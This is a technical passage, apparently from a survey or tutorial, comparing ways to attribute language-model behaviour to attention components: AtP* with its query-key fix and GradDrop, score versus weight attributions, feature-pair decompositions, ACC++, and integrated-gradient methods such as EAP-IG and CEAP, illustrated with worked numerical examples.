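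Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that would cover some of these cases. It estimates the effect of an edge from an earlier component into a query or key by computing how much the component changes that query or key and then recomputing the softmax. Because every source needs its own recalculation, the main part of the computation for these edges can grow by a factor of as much as $(T+1)/2$, or about 50 for a prompt of 100 tokens. They compare how much computation several versions need but do not test their accuracy. Each edge estimate also recomputes only the softmax at the end of that edge, so an effect that must pass through a second saturated head would still vanish from the estimate.

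### GradDrop and cancelling effects

A component can affect the metric directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. If these effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in estimating one of them can bring the estimated total close to zero, even when no softmax is saturated. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is only 0.001.

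GradDrop breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. For each of the model's $L$ layers, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and computes a new estimate $\hat I_\ell$ for every component. The final score on one pair of prompts is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping a component's own layer removes its effect. If the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one of them, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, while the other estimates stay near zero. The score therefore rises from about zero to 0.09. Its closeness to the true 0.10 is a coincidence, but a component with this score is much less likely to disappear from the ranking.

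To check whether cancellation caused the errors that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three of the worst neuron false negatives. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel an indirect one, but two indirect effects could have cancelled each other.

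### Verified recall in Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They ran separate tests for attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs) and for neurons, using the negative log probability of the correct next token as the metric. Their "cost of verified recall" is the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the $K$ largest true effects, including the compute for the estimates. A perfect ranking would need $K$ passes.

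AtP\* did better than plain attribution patching. The published results are curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than the size of the gains. When the target is 90% of the important components rather than all of them, the curves show that only a small minority were false negatives for AtP\*.

On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, the query-key fix produced most of the improvement for attention components in Pythia-12B. The fix makes no difference for neurons, where the gains came from GradDrop, which greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives.

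The two parts also differ in how much compute they need. GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the calculation reuses intermediate results. With that reuse, a 36-layer model needs the equivalent of about 37 forward passes, counting a backward pass as two. This adds little to a search that verifies a thousand components, but a lot to one that only aims to find the top ten. GradDrop therefore looked worse than the fix alone on a summary measure that gives small and large searches similar weight, even where it removed false negatives.

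Since the Barcelona prompts may be an easy case, Kramár and colleagues also patched between two unrelated passages of ordinary text, and attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective. They then averaged over 120 prompt pairs in which the model identifies who receives an object, and separately over 100 pairs in which it chooses between "a" and "an". The fix remained useful for attention components, but GradDrop helped less, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

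Based on these results, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, the query-key fix without GradDrop for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. The results come from five sets of prompts, three of them single pairs, and one family of models. They expect the advice to transfer to other language models but leave open the possibility that much larger models behave differently.

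### Bounding the effects that AtP\* misses

Neither half of AtP\* guarantees a complete list, so Kramár and colleagues follow it with their random-subset check. For a threshold $\theta$, they test the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least $\theta$, and they repeat this for each component outside the top candidates. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ at which they can reject the hypothesis for every one of these components. Since a single failure to reject raises the bound, they don't need to correct for the number of tests.

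If pairs of components interact, the expected error in a component's estimated effect is the sum of its interactions with all others, multiplied by the probability of including a component in a subset. In the experiments with random subsets, this probability was 0.01 or 0.03. For the two keys that carry the same information, patching either one changes the output by −0.003, while patching both changes it by −0.983. Their interaction is therefore −0.977, which at a probability of 0.01 shifts the estimate for each key by only about −0.01. A low bound on individual effects therefore doesn't rule out a large joint effect. Many small interactions with the same sign could also add up to a larger error.

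Checking a whole task takes relatively little compute because each run can use a different pair of prompts. In the test on many pairs, the check used substantially less compute than verifying 1,024 candidates on every pair. There were no large false negatives, and the bound kept falling with more runs.

### Two later claims about AtP\*

Edin and colleagues write in their 2025 GIM paper that AtP\* ignores the contribution of normalization in the softmax, but the equations contradict this. The fix for queries recomputes all the weights with their shared denominator, and the fix for keys accounts for normalization by subtracting $\bar g$. Without that subtraction, the key estimate would count only the change in the patched token's own weight, multiplied by $g_t$. In the three-token example, this would give the wrong sign, −0.65 instead of 0.78.

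They also describe AtP\* as a rule for backpropagating through the softmax, although the fix multiplies a finite change in the attention weights by an ordinary gradient. In their layer-by-layer comparison on Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did better than the other methods in early layers, and integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late ones. The version of AtP\* they tested included only the softmax correction, and they replaced representations with layer averages instead of patching individual queries and keys, so the comparison is weak evidence about the fix in its original use.

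*When Attribution Patching Lies* is partly right to claim that AtP\* uses only local curvature, meaning the second derivative of the nonlinearity next to the patched component. The fix corrects only the softmax next to the query or key, and the example with $\text{sigmoid}(10o-5)$ shows how much error later layers can add. But the fix computes the full change in the attention weights, including all higher-order terms, rather than using a second derivative. It then applies a gradient that depends on the rest of the network. GradDrop isn't local either, since it changes the gradient through other layers.

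The same paper reports that AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. There was no official code, so Zhang and Wang wrote their own version, and their description differs from the original on both parts. They say the fix linearizes the softmax, but the original fix avoids doing so. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list the same compute as for plain attribution patching, which is too little for GradDrop's backward pass per layer. They also patched head outputs, and the original fix doesn't change the estimates for those, so the improvement must come from something else in their version. The Pythia experiments by Kramár and colleagues remain the direct evidence for the query-key fix.

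## Attributing to attention scores or to attention weights

The query-key fix needs a second prompt to compute how a patch changes the attention weights. A method that uses only one prompt must attribute the metric either to the scores, before the softmax, or to the weights, after it.

### Gradients before and after the softmax

Saturation doesn't shrink the gradient on an attention weight, $g_j = r \cdot v_j$, because this gradient doesn't pass through the head's own softmax. In the two-key example, the gradients on the two weights are 1 and 0 at any score gap.

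But no weight can move alone. The weights sum to 1, so the changes $\delta_j$ that a softmax can produce always sum to zero, and

$$\sum_j g_j\,\delta_j = \sum_j (g_j - b)\,\delta_j$$

for any constant $b$. Only differences between the gradients describe a possible change. In the three-token example, where the gradients are 1, 3 and 0, moving 0.1 of the attention from the first token to the second raises the output by $0.1 \times (3-1) = 0.2$. If we added 100 to all three values, every gradient would rise by 100, but the same move would still be worth 0.2. A large gradient on a weight is therefore no evidence that it matters whether the head attends to that token or another.

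The differences also don't measure how much the scores must change to shift the attention. In the two-key example, the difference is 1 whether the score gap is 1 or 100, but the query must change a hundred times as much in the second case to give the tokens equal attention.

The gradient on a score, $a_j(g_j - \bar g)$, does respect the competition between tokens, but it vanishes when attention saturates.

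### Multiplying gradients by scores or weights

A common attribution method multiplies a quantity by its gradient to get a linear estimate of what the quantity contributes compared with a value of zero. Zero has no special meaning for attention scores, because a token with a score of zero can receive nearly all the attention or almost none, depending on the other scores.

Adding a constant $c$ to all of a query's scores leaves the head unchanged, but it adds $c\,a_j(g_j - \bar g)$ to token $j$'s attribution. These additions sum to zero, so the total stays the same while its division among the tokens changes. The three-token example gives the following attributions:

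| Attribution | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score times gradient, scores 2, 1, 0 | −0.531 | 0.392 | 0 | −0.140 |
| Score times gradient, scores 1, 0, −1 | −0.266 | 0 | 0.126 | −0.140 |
| Score times gradient, scores 0, −1, −2 | 0 | −0.392 | 0.252 | −0.140 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0 | 1.399 |

The head computes the same output in all three versions, but the second token's attribution changes from positive to negative. Real models can have such constants in their scores, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally. Attribution patching has a related ambiguity. When we patch a query, the total estimate is well defined, but how it is divided among the individual scores depends on the constants in the clean and corrupted scores.

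We can remove the ambiguity by attributing to pairs of tokens:

$$\sum_j z_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_{j<m} a_j a_m\,(z_j - z_m)(g_j - g_m).$$

Every term on the right contains a score gap, so a constant added to every score cancels. In the example, the pairs contribute −0.326 (first and second token), 0.120 (first and third) and 0.066 (second and third). The factor $a_ja_m$ still makes the terms vanish when attention saturates. With two keys and a score gap of 10, the only term is 0.00045.

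Multiplying weights by their gradients has a simpler interpretation. The sum is

$$\sum_j a_j g_j = r \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = r \cdot o,$$

which is the contribution of the value path. This also holds token by token. The query's output gives $v_j$ a gradient of $a_j r$, and multiplying this by $v_j$ gives $a_jg_j$ again. Weight times gradient thus credits each token with what its value supplied, given the attention it received.

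A token's contribution to the output differs from the effect of ignoring the token. The first token contributes 0.665 of the output, but setting its score to minus infinity raises the output by 0.79 because the softmax redistributes its attention weight to the other two tokens.

### Score gaps as targets

To explain why a head attends where it does, we can use a score gap as the quantity to attribute, in place of the metric. For two tokens $j$ and $m$,

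$$\log\frac{a_j}{a_m} = z_j - z_m = \frac{q\cdot(k_j-k_m)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The gap is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query for fixed keys and in the keys for a fixed query. Its derivative with respect to the query is $(k_j-k_m)/\sqrt d$ no matter how concentrated the attention is. In the two-key example, this derivative is 1, so changing the query by −20 changes the gap by exactly −20. If a patch changes both the query and the keys, the exact change in the gap has one extra term, the product of the two changes.

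A score gap isn't in units of the metric, though. Widening the gap from 10 to 30 raises the metric by 0.00005, while reversing it from 10 to −10, also a change of 20, lowers the metric by 0.9999. To know whether the head's choice matters, we still need $g_j - g_m$ and the weights.

With many tokens, we also have to choose a competitor, such as the token that receives the attention on the corrupted prompt. The log odds of a weight include all the competitors at once:

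$$\log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j} = z_j - \log\sum_{m\neq j} e^{z_m}.$$

They don't saturate either, but the logarithm of a sum doesn't split exactly into separate contributions, while a single score gap does.

### Splitting scores into pairs of features

The residual stream is a sum, so we can split a score by splitting the two vectors that enter it. If $x_i = \sum_\alpha u_\alpha$ at the query's position and $x_j = \sum_\beta w_\beta$ at the key's, then

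$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (W_Q u_\alpha)\cdot(W_K w_\beta).$$

Each term corresponds to one part of the query token and one part of the key token. The parts can be the outputs of earlier components or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Researchers try to describe each vector, or feature, by the text that activates it.

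In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such features to fill a gap in their attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another in a prompt but treated attention weights as constants. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" token but not why the model attended there. To explain this, they split the attention score into terms for pairs of features, plus terms for biases and for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The terms add up to the score once the normalization before the head is linearized. To find the relevant heads, they multiply each head's attention weight by the strength with which its value and output matrices connect two features. This is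 a value-path quantity, so their method uses weights to find which heads carry information and scores to explain where those heads attend.

For "Sally", the important pairs included features for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the features only where they entered the keys of the relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads. Removing these features from the "Sally" token made the model predict generic aunt names. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate. In another case, where the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries moved the attention of the relevant heads and changed the answer from yes to no.

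These interventions are good evidence that the features help direct attention in the chosen prompts. The paper doesn't measure how often the method finds the right explanation, and the labels for heads may not hold on other prompts. Heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, which is one reason HeadVis, a head visualization tool described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes feature attributions through queries and keys.

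An exact decomposition can also be hard to read because it has so many query-key pairs. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 until only 0.22% of its attention connections remained active, with almost no loss in prediction accuracy. Explaining 90% of the influence between two features then required 16.1 times fewer pairs. However, the explanation applies to the altered model, which adds a gate to each connection. The probability that a gate opens is the sigmoid of that connection's query-key dot product, so adding a constant to all scores no longer leaves attention unchanged.

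*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices into subcomponents instead of splitting the activations. In a small model, it finds two subcomponents of the key weights that have overlapping roles and tend to work with the same subcomponents of the value weights. The analysis doesn't yet cover interactions across attention layers.

### Competing tokens

Explaining a token's attention score doesn't explain its attention weight, because the weight depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a name has a score of 10, of which 8 comes from features that all names share and 2 from a feature that matches the query. A second name has only the shared 8. The shared features account for most of the first name's score, but they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. If there are no other tokens, the matching feature alone gives the first name 88% of the attention.

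Kamath and colleagues found a contribution of this kind in a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue". A bias on the query side interacted with general name features on the key side, which helps explain why the heads attend to names but not why they attend to one name over another. They acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain competition between positions. It computes scores for every position, including negative contributions, but someone has to inspect them by hand to find the tokens that lost the competition.

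Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, searched for competitors explicitly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and described its features by rules. A simple rule might be that a feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". They also looked for distractors, key features that attract more attention than the one in the rule but have values that suppress the output feature. For example, one feature responds to "com" after "://" unless "twitter" appears in the text and draws attention away.

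Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a simple rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also inserted one to four copies of the distracting word, and the activation fell further with each copy. This supports the claim that the distractor itself suppresses the feature. It is less clear how many features have a distractor, because the paper gives the share as over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different places.

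The rules only approximate attention. About 100 pairs describe most features well, but the approximation is worse in later layers. Friedman and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the pairs, by the size of the weights and by a gradient that passes through the softmax. The gradient found more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but it also produced more false alarms. It could still underestimate the importance of a pair that has already saturated the head.

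A method by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, builds the comparison between tokens into the decomposition. It collects queries with two sets of keys, $k^+$ that match the query in some chosen respect and $k^-$ that don't, and computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-\top}].$$

The trace of this matrix is $\mathbb{E}[q\cdot k^+] - \mathbb{E}[q\cdot k^-]$, which is the average score gap between matching and non-matching keys multiplied by $\sqrt d$. Anything that all keys share cancels in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength, gives the parts of the query and key spaces that carry the feature.

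Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on artificial data with two known features. The method recovered the number of dimensions in each feature, as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When they swapped the feature coordinates of two keys, all the attention moved from one token to the other.

They then tested Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Llama heads that pick out items of a requested category, each of five categories needed only one dimension. Exchanging these five coordinates moved much more attention than exchanging five random ones, but did not move all of it. Other heads, which find the box that contains an object, used 2 or 3 dimensions for the order in which objects appeared and 9 or 10 for the objects' identities. Changing both parts moved most of the attention.

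The contrast finds only features that the experimenter has thought of. Lee and colleagues also split each token's score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. Comparing these parts across boxes, including those the head should ignore, shows how the boxes compete for attention. A large remainder isn't necessarily a failure, because a remainder that is the same for every token has no effect on attention.

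Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the score between every pair of features from the model's weights alone. They studied two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's average scores were negative in almost every layer, which they rightly consider no contradiction because only differences between scores affect attention. Their graphs of average scores across layers are weak evidence about attention, because the softmax in their calculation discards each query feature's average over all keys.

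Liu and Deng's main classification avoids this problem by applying a softmax to each query feature's scores. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive more than 95% of the attention. A key hub receives an average of more than 25% of the attention from its ten strongest queries. Liu and Deng removed such features on real prompts and measured the change in attention. For query specialists, the median change was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for a comparable feature, and for key hubs it was 9 to 37 times as large.

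These ratios show that the weights contain useful information about where features direct attention. The ratios don't explain a particular attention weight, because they come from a simulated competition between all the features in the dictionary. In a prompt, the competition is between tokens, each with several active features.

### Removing contributions until attention moves

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which deals with competition by recomputing the attention weight itself. The method starts with one head attending to one token. It splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, and the head's combined query-key matrix into its singular directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. On the query side, each signal contributes to the score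 of every token the head can attend to, and these contributions add up to the exact scores.

ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path. It then removes signals in that order, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation, and ACC++ repeats the procedure on the heads that produced them. A signal that raises all scores equally gets zero attribution because it doesn't change the weight.

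*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced the original method, ACC, which replaced the softmax with a linear measure, the difference between a token's score and the average score of the others. This measure doesn't saturate, but a single strong competitor may barely change it. If one token has a score of 10 and 999 others have 0, its attention weight is 0.957. Raising one competitor's score to 10 lowers the weight to 0.489 but lowers the linear measure only from 10 to 9.99.

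Franco and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks with GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. On the task of identifying who receives an object, ACC++ reduced the average number of connections in a circuit from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma. Across all the published comparisons, its circuits had 50% to 99% fewer connections. A smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate, especially since both methods' circuits only have to satisfy a condition on attention. Better evidence of accuracy is that the ACC++ circuits overlapped strongly with those from patching methods, and that removing selected signals often changed task performance while barely altering the residual stream.

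The signals can also show differences that a list of heads would miss. GPT-2 uses the same head to copy the recipient's name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. When it comes second, the head receives signals that an automatic procedure described as marking the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the signals reflect more general parallel structure. Such descriptions are tentative because language models wrote and judged them. A signal counted as interpretable if a statistical test showed that its description fit its strongest contexts better than random ones. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

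ACC++ finds a set of signals whose removal is enough to redirect attention, but this set may omit other signals that supported the original attention. Suppose a gap of 1 between two tokens' attention scores consists of contributions of 6, 6 and −11. Removing one contribution of 6 lowers the top weight from 0.73 to 0.007, so with a threshold of 0.5 the search stops and omits the second contribution of 6. If either of two signals is sufficient on its own to keep attention on the token, however, the search has to remove both.

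Saturation is less of a problem for this ranking than for attribution patching, because all the signals affect the same weight. With two tokens, the gradient of that weight for each signal is the signal's contribution to the score gap multiplied by the same $a_1a_2$, so the order stays the same even when that factor is tiny. An integrated gradient along a path that scales all the signals together gives the same order. With more tokens, the two methods can rank the signals differently. The ordinary gradient weights each competing token by the attention it currently receives, so it can be small for a signal whose main effect is to lower the score of a token that would otherwise receive the most attention.

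## Integrating gradients along a path

In the two-key example, the metric is almost flat at both ends of the patch and changes by almost 1 in between. Integrated gradients average the gradient over the whole path, including the steep part in the middle.

### Completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They motivated the method with a function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. The function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a method that relies on that gradient assigns the input zero attribution.

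Let $F$ be the metric as a function of some set of numbers $w$, and let $w$ move in a straight line from $u$ to $u'$. The integrated gradient of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (u'_i-u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}\big(u+\alpha(u'-u)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Attribution patching has the same form, except that it uses the gradient at $\alpha = 0$ instead of the average gradient along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues start the path at a baseline, such as a black image, and end it at the input they want to explain. Here the path runs from the clean to the corrupted values, to match patching. Reversing the path changes only the sign of the attribution.

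The attributions add up to the total change in the metric, a property called completeness. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(u+\alpha(u'-u)\big) = \sum_i (u'_i-u_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}\big(u+\alpha(u'-u)\big).$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the left side becomes $F(u') - F(u)$. In the two-key example there is only one component, the score gap, and its attribution is

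$$-20\int_0^1 \text{sigmoid}'(10-20\alpha)\,d\alpha = \text{sigmoid}(-10)-\text{sigmoid}(10) = -0.9999.$$

This is the true effect.

With more than one component, completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among them. Suppose the score gap is the product of a query of 5 and a key difference of 2. When both fall to 0, the metric drops by 0.50. If one reaches 0 before the other starts to move, it receives the full −0.50, because the gap is already 0 by then. Along the straight line, each receives −0.25. Both orders and the straight line satisfy completeness, yet patching either quantity alone has an effect of −0.50.

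Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it gives equal credit to variables that play identical roles, and they argued that no other path does so in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four sets of axioms that each single out the method. Such axioms are reasons to prefer one way of dividing credit, but they don't make the credit match the effects of individual patches.

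The attribution also depends on where the path ends. Ending the two-key path at a query of zero gives −0.50, because zero scores produce even attention rather than no attention. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as a baseline for text, though they acknowledge that these aren't a valid input. Patching uses a corrupted prompt instead, but then the attributions explain only the difference between the original and corrupted prompts.

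### Step counts at a saturated softmax

In practice, researchers approximate the integral with an average over $m$ points. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so they want $m$ to be small. The table gives estimates for the two-key example with five points. Left endpoints include the clean input and exclude the corrupted one, and right endpoints do the reverse.

| Change in score gap | Exact integral | Left endpoints | Right endpoints | Midpoints |
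|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to −10 | −0.9999 | −0.86 | −0.86 | −1.14 |
| 10 to 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 30 to −30 | −1.00 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −3.00 |

In the first row, the midpoints fall at gaps of 8, 4, 0, −4 and −8. The slope at 0 is 0.25, which accounts for 87% of the midpoint estimate. The endpoint rule skips 0, so its estimate is too low. Nearly all of the change happens between gaps of about 5 and −5, however far the patch moves the scores, so a patch that moves them further needs proportionally more steps. Ten steps bring the first row within 0.2% of the true value with either rule, but five steps are far too few for the last row.

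Papers differ in which points on the path they use. The best-known version for circuits, described below, includes the clean input but not the corrupted one, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does the opposite. In the second row, this choice alone changes the estimate from −0.25 to −0.75. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because their error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. That rate applies once the steps are small compared with the steep part of the curve. With five steps in the first row, the midpoint error is slightly larger than the endpoint error.

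Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in the output, and adding steps if they don't. Every bad entry in the table would have failed this check.

### Interpolating one activation

The path can vary a single activation while everything else stays at its clean value. The activation's attributions then add up to exactly the effect that activation patching measures. But activation patching gets the same number from one forward pass, so there is no reason to integrate for one component at a time.

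Moving many components together takes less computation than moving each one separately, but it changes the result. If all the components of a layer move from clean to corrupted values at once, their attributions add up to the effect of patching the whole layer. The two keys that carried the same information each get half of their large joint effect, although patching either one alone barely changes the output.

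### Scaling attention weights towards zero

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, put the path through the attention weights instead. For one layer of BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, they scale the weights of all heads from zero to their actual values and compute

$$\text{Attr}_{ij} = a_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}}\,d\alpha,$$

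where $A$ contains all the layer's attention weights. They use 20 steps.

This path bypasses the softmax, so saturation doesn't shrink the attributions. It also passes through weights that a softmax can't produce, because at $\alpha = 0.5$ each query's weights sum to one half. Scaling every weight by $\alpha$ scales every head's output by $\alpha$, so the attributions in a layer add up to the difference that its attention output makes compared with no output. In the two-key example, the attributions are 0.99995 and 0, practically the same as for any other large score gap. They don't show that a different query would have chosen the second token.

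Averaging gradients along the path helps when the layers after the head are nonlinear, because the attribution then uses gradients from the whole range between no output and full output. If everything after the head is linear, the attribution is weight times gradient.

Hao and colleagues show one example from one BERT head, in which connections with a separator token have relatively large attention weights but little attribution. They also used the attributions to choose which heads to remove. On MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT kept an accuracy of about 60% with only a tenth of its heads, compared with about 40% when a first-order estimate chose the heads. This supports the method as a measure of what heads contribute, but it doesn't test whether the method explains where they attend, because removing a head sets its output to zero, which is where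 the path begins.

*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that this starting point isn't a consistent neutral state for the model, because other heads and the residual stream stay active. The same is true of most patches. The missing competition between tokens seems the more serious problem for anyone interested in queries and keys.

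One can avoid it by moving the weights from their clean values $a_j$ to the values $a'_j$ that a patched query would produce. They then sum to 1 at every point, and the estimate is

$$\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\int_0^1 g_j(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

where $g_j(\alpha)$ is the gradient on weight $j$ at that point of the path. This is the query-key fix with an averaged gradient in place of the clean one. When the metric is $\text{sigmoid}(10o-5)$, the fix alone gives −0.067 for a true effect of −0.987, while five midpoints of this path give −0.991. But every patched query would need its own path, and a direct patch is cheaper.

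### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. They interpolate the token embeddings, so one set of runs serves every edge in the model. With $z$ and $z'$ for the clean and corrupted embeddings, and $y_c$ and $y'_c$ for the clean and corrupted outputs of component $c$, the edge from $c$ to component $d$ gets the score

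$$(y'_c-y_c)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_d\,\mathcal L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right),$$

where $\nabla_d\,\mathcal L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $d$. (Hanna and colleagues use a loss, the negative of the metric, which reverses the sign.)

They chose $m = 5$. In theory this takes five times as long as EAP, but the total is lower because the corrupted run is needed only once. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, EAP needs 4 forward passes and EAP-IG needs 16. A later paper measured a ratio close to this predicted factor of four. On GPT-2 Small, for the task of identifying who receives an object, EAP took 12.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 49.7. A similar method that interpolates the components' outputs performed about as well, but it needs more computation as the model gets deeper.

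Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks with GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges. They corrupted every edge outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained, which they call faithfulness, on a scale from 0 (the corrupted model) to 1 (the full model). EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on all six tasks. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits when the model had to choose a later year, and at least 0.2 when it had to name a capital's country. On the recipient task, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the difference in logits as the metric, while circuits from exact activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

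The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms EAP because it estimates patching effects more accurately. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects, higher than EAP's. But its total error wasn't consistently lower, and EAP ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG's ranking overlapped more with the true ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with saturated attention. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of up to nearly 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and many heads were left with no input. That edge reaches the MLP layer without passing through the softmax, although its later effects might pass through it.

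### Activations that don't move in a straight line

EAP-IG's embeddings move in a straight line, but the activations inside the model generally don't. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in each activation, as if every step changed it equally. Completeness therefore doesn't carry over to internal activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that uses EAP-IG as its recommended default, says the method satisfies completeness. This is correct for a path through the activations, which is how the toolkit describes it, but not in general for a path through the embeddings.

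The difference can be large when one head feeds another. Let the first head's score gap move evenly from 10 to −10, and let its output $o$ set the second head's gap to $20o - 10$. The second gap stays near 10 for the first third of the path, drops quickly in the middle, and stays near −10 for the last third. The steep part of the second softmax takes up so little of the path that the average slope is about 0.0104. Multiplying this by the gap's change of −20 gives −0.21, but patching the second head's query has an effect of −0.9999. The −0.21 is the exact integral, so more steps wouldn't help.

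Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in the activation over that step, a quantity known as conductance:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big).$$

Here $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$. With enough steps this gives −0.9999 for the second gap. Their method, CEAP, needs about as much compute as EAP-IG because the interpolated runs already provide the activations. They also prove that conductance ranks the parts of a sum correctly, which EAP-IG is not guaranteed to do. If the metric is a sum of functions that each depend on a different activation, each activation's conductance equals the change in its own term, again by the fundamental theorem.

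CEAP doesn't solve the problem of too few steps. With five endpoints, CEAP's sum for the second head is −0.009, and EAP-IG's is −0.005. Both miss the effect because none of the five points falls where the second softmax is steep.

### Flat stretches of the path

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) had already found that long flat stretches of the path can dominate the attributions in image models. They tracked the logit of the correct class as they scaled an image from the zero baseline to its full values. In Inception-v3, the logit completed 90% of its rise in the first 28% of the path, on average, but the attributions from the remaining 72% had a norm about 2.5 times that of the attributions from the first part.

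This is consistent with completeness. The attributions from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in the logit, but individual pixels can have large positive and negative attributions that cancel. Leaving out the flat part produced attributions that better predicted the effect of removing pixels and changed less when the image was slightly perturbed.

A saturated softmax creates a different kind of flat stretch. The part of the gradient that passes through the scores is close to zero there, so the stretch adds almost nothing to the integral through that route, and no noise. Miglani and colleagues describe the same effect for the softmax at a network's output, which can suppress gradients once the probability approaches 1.

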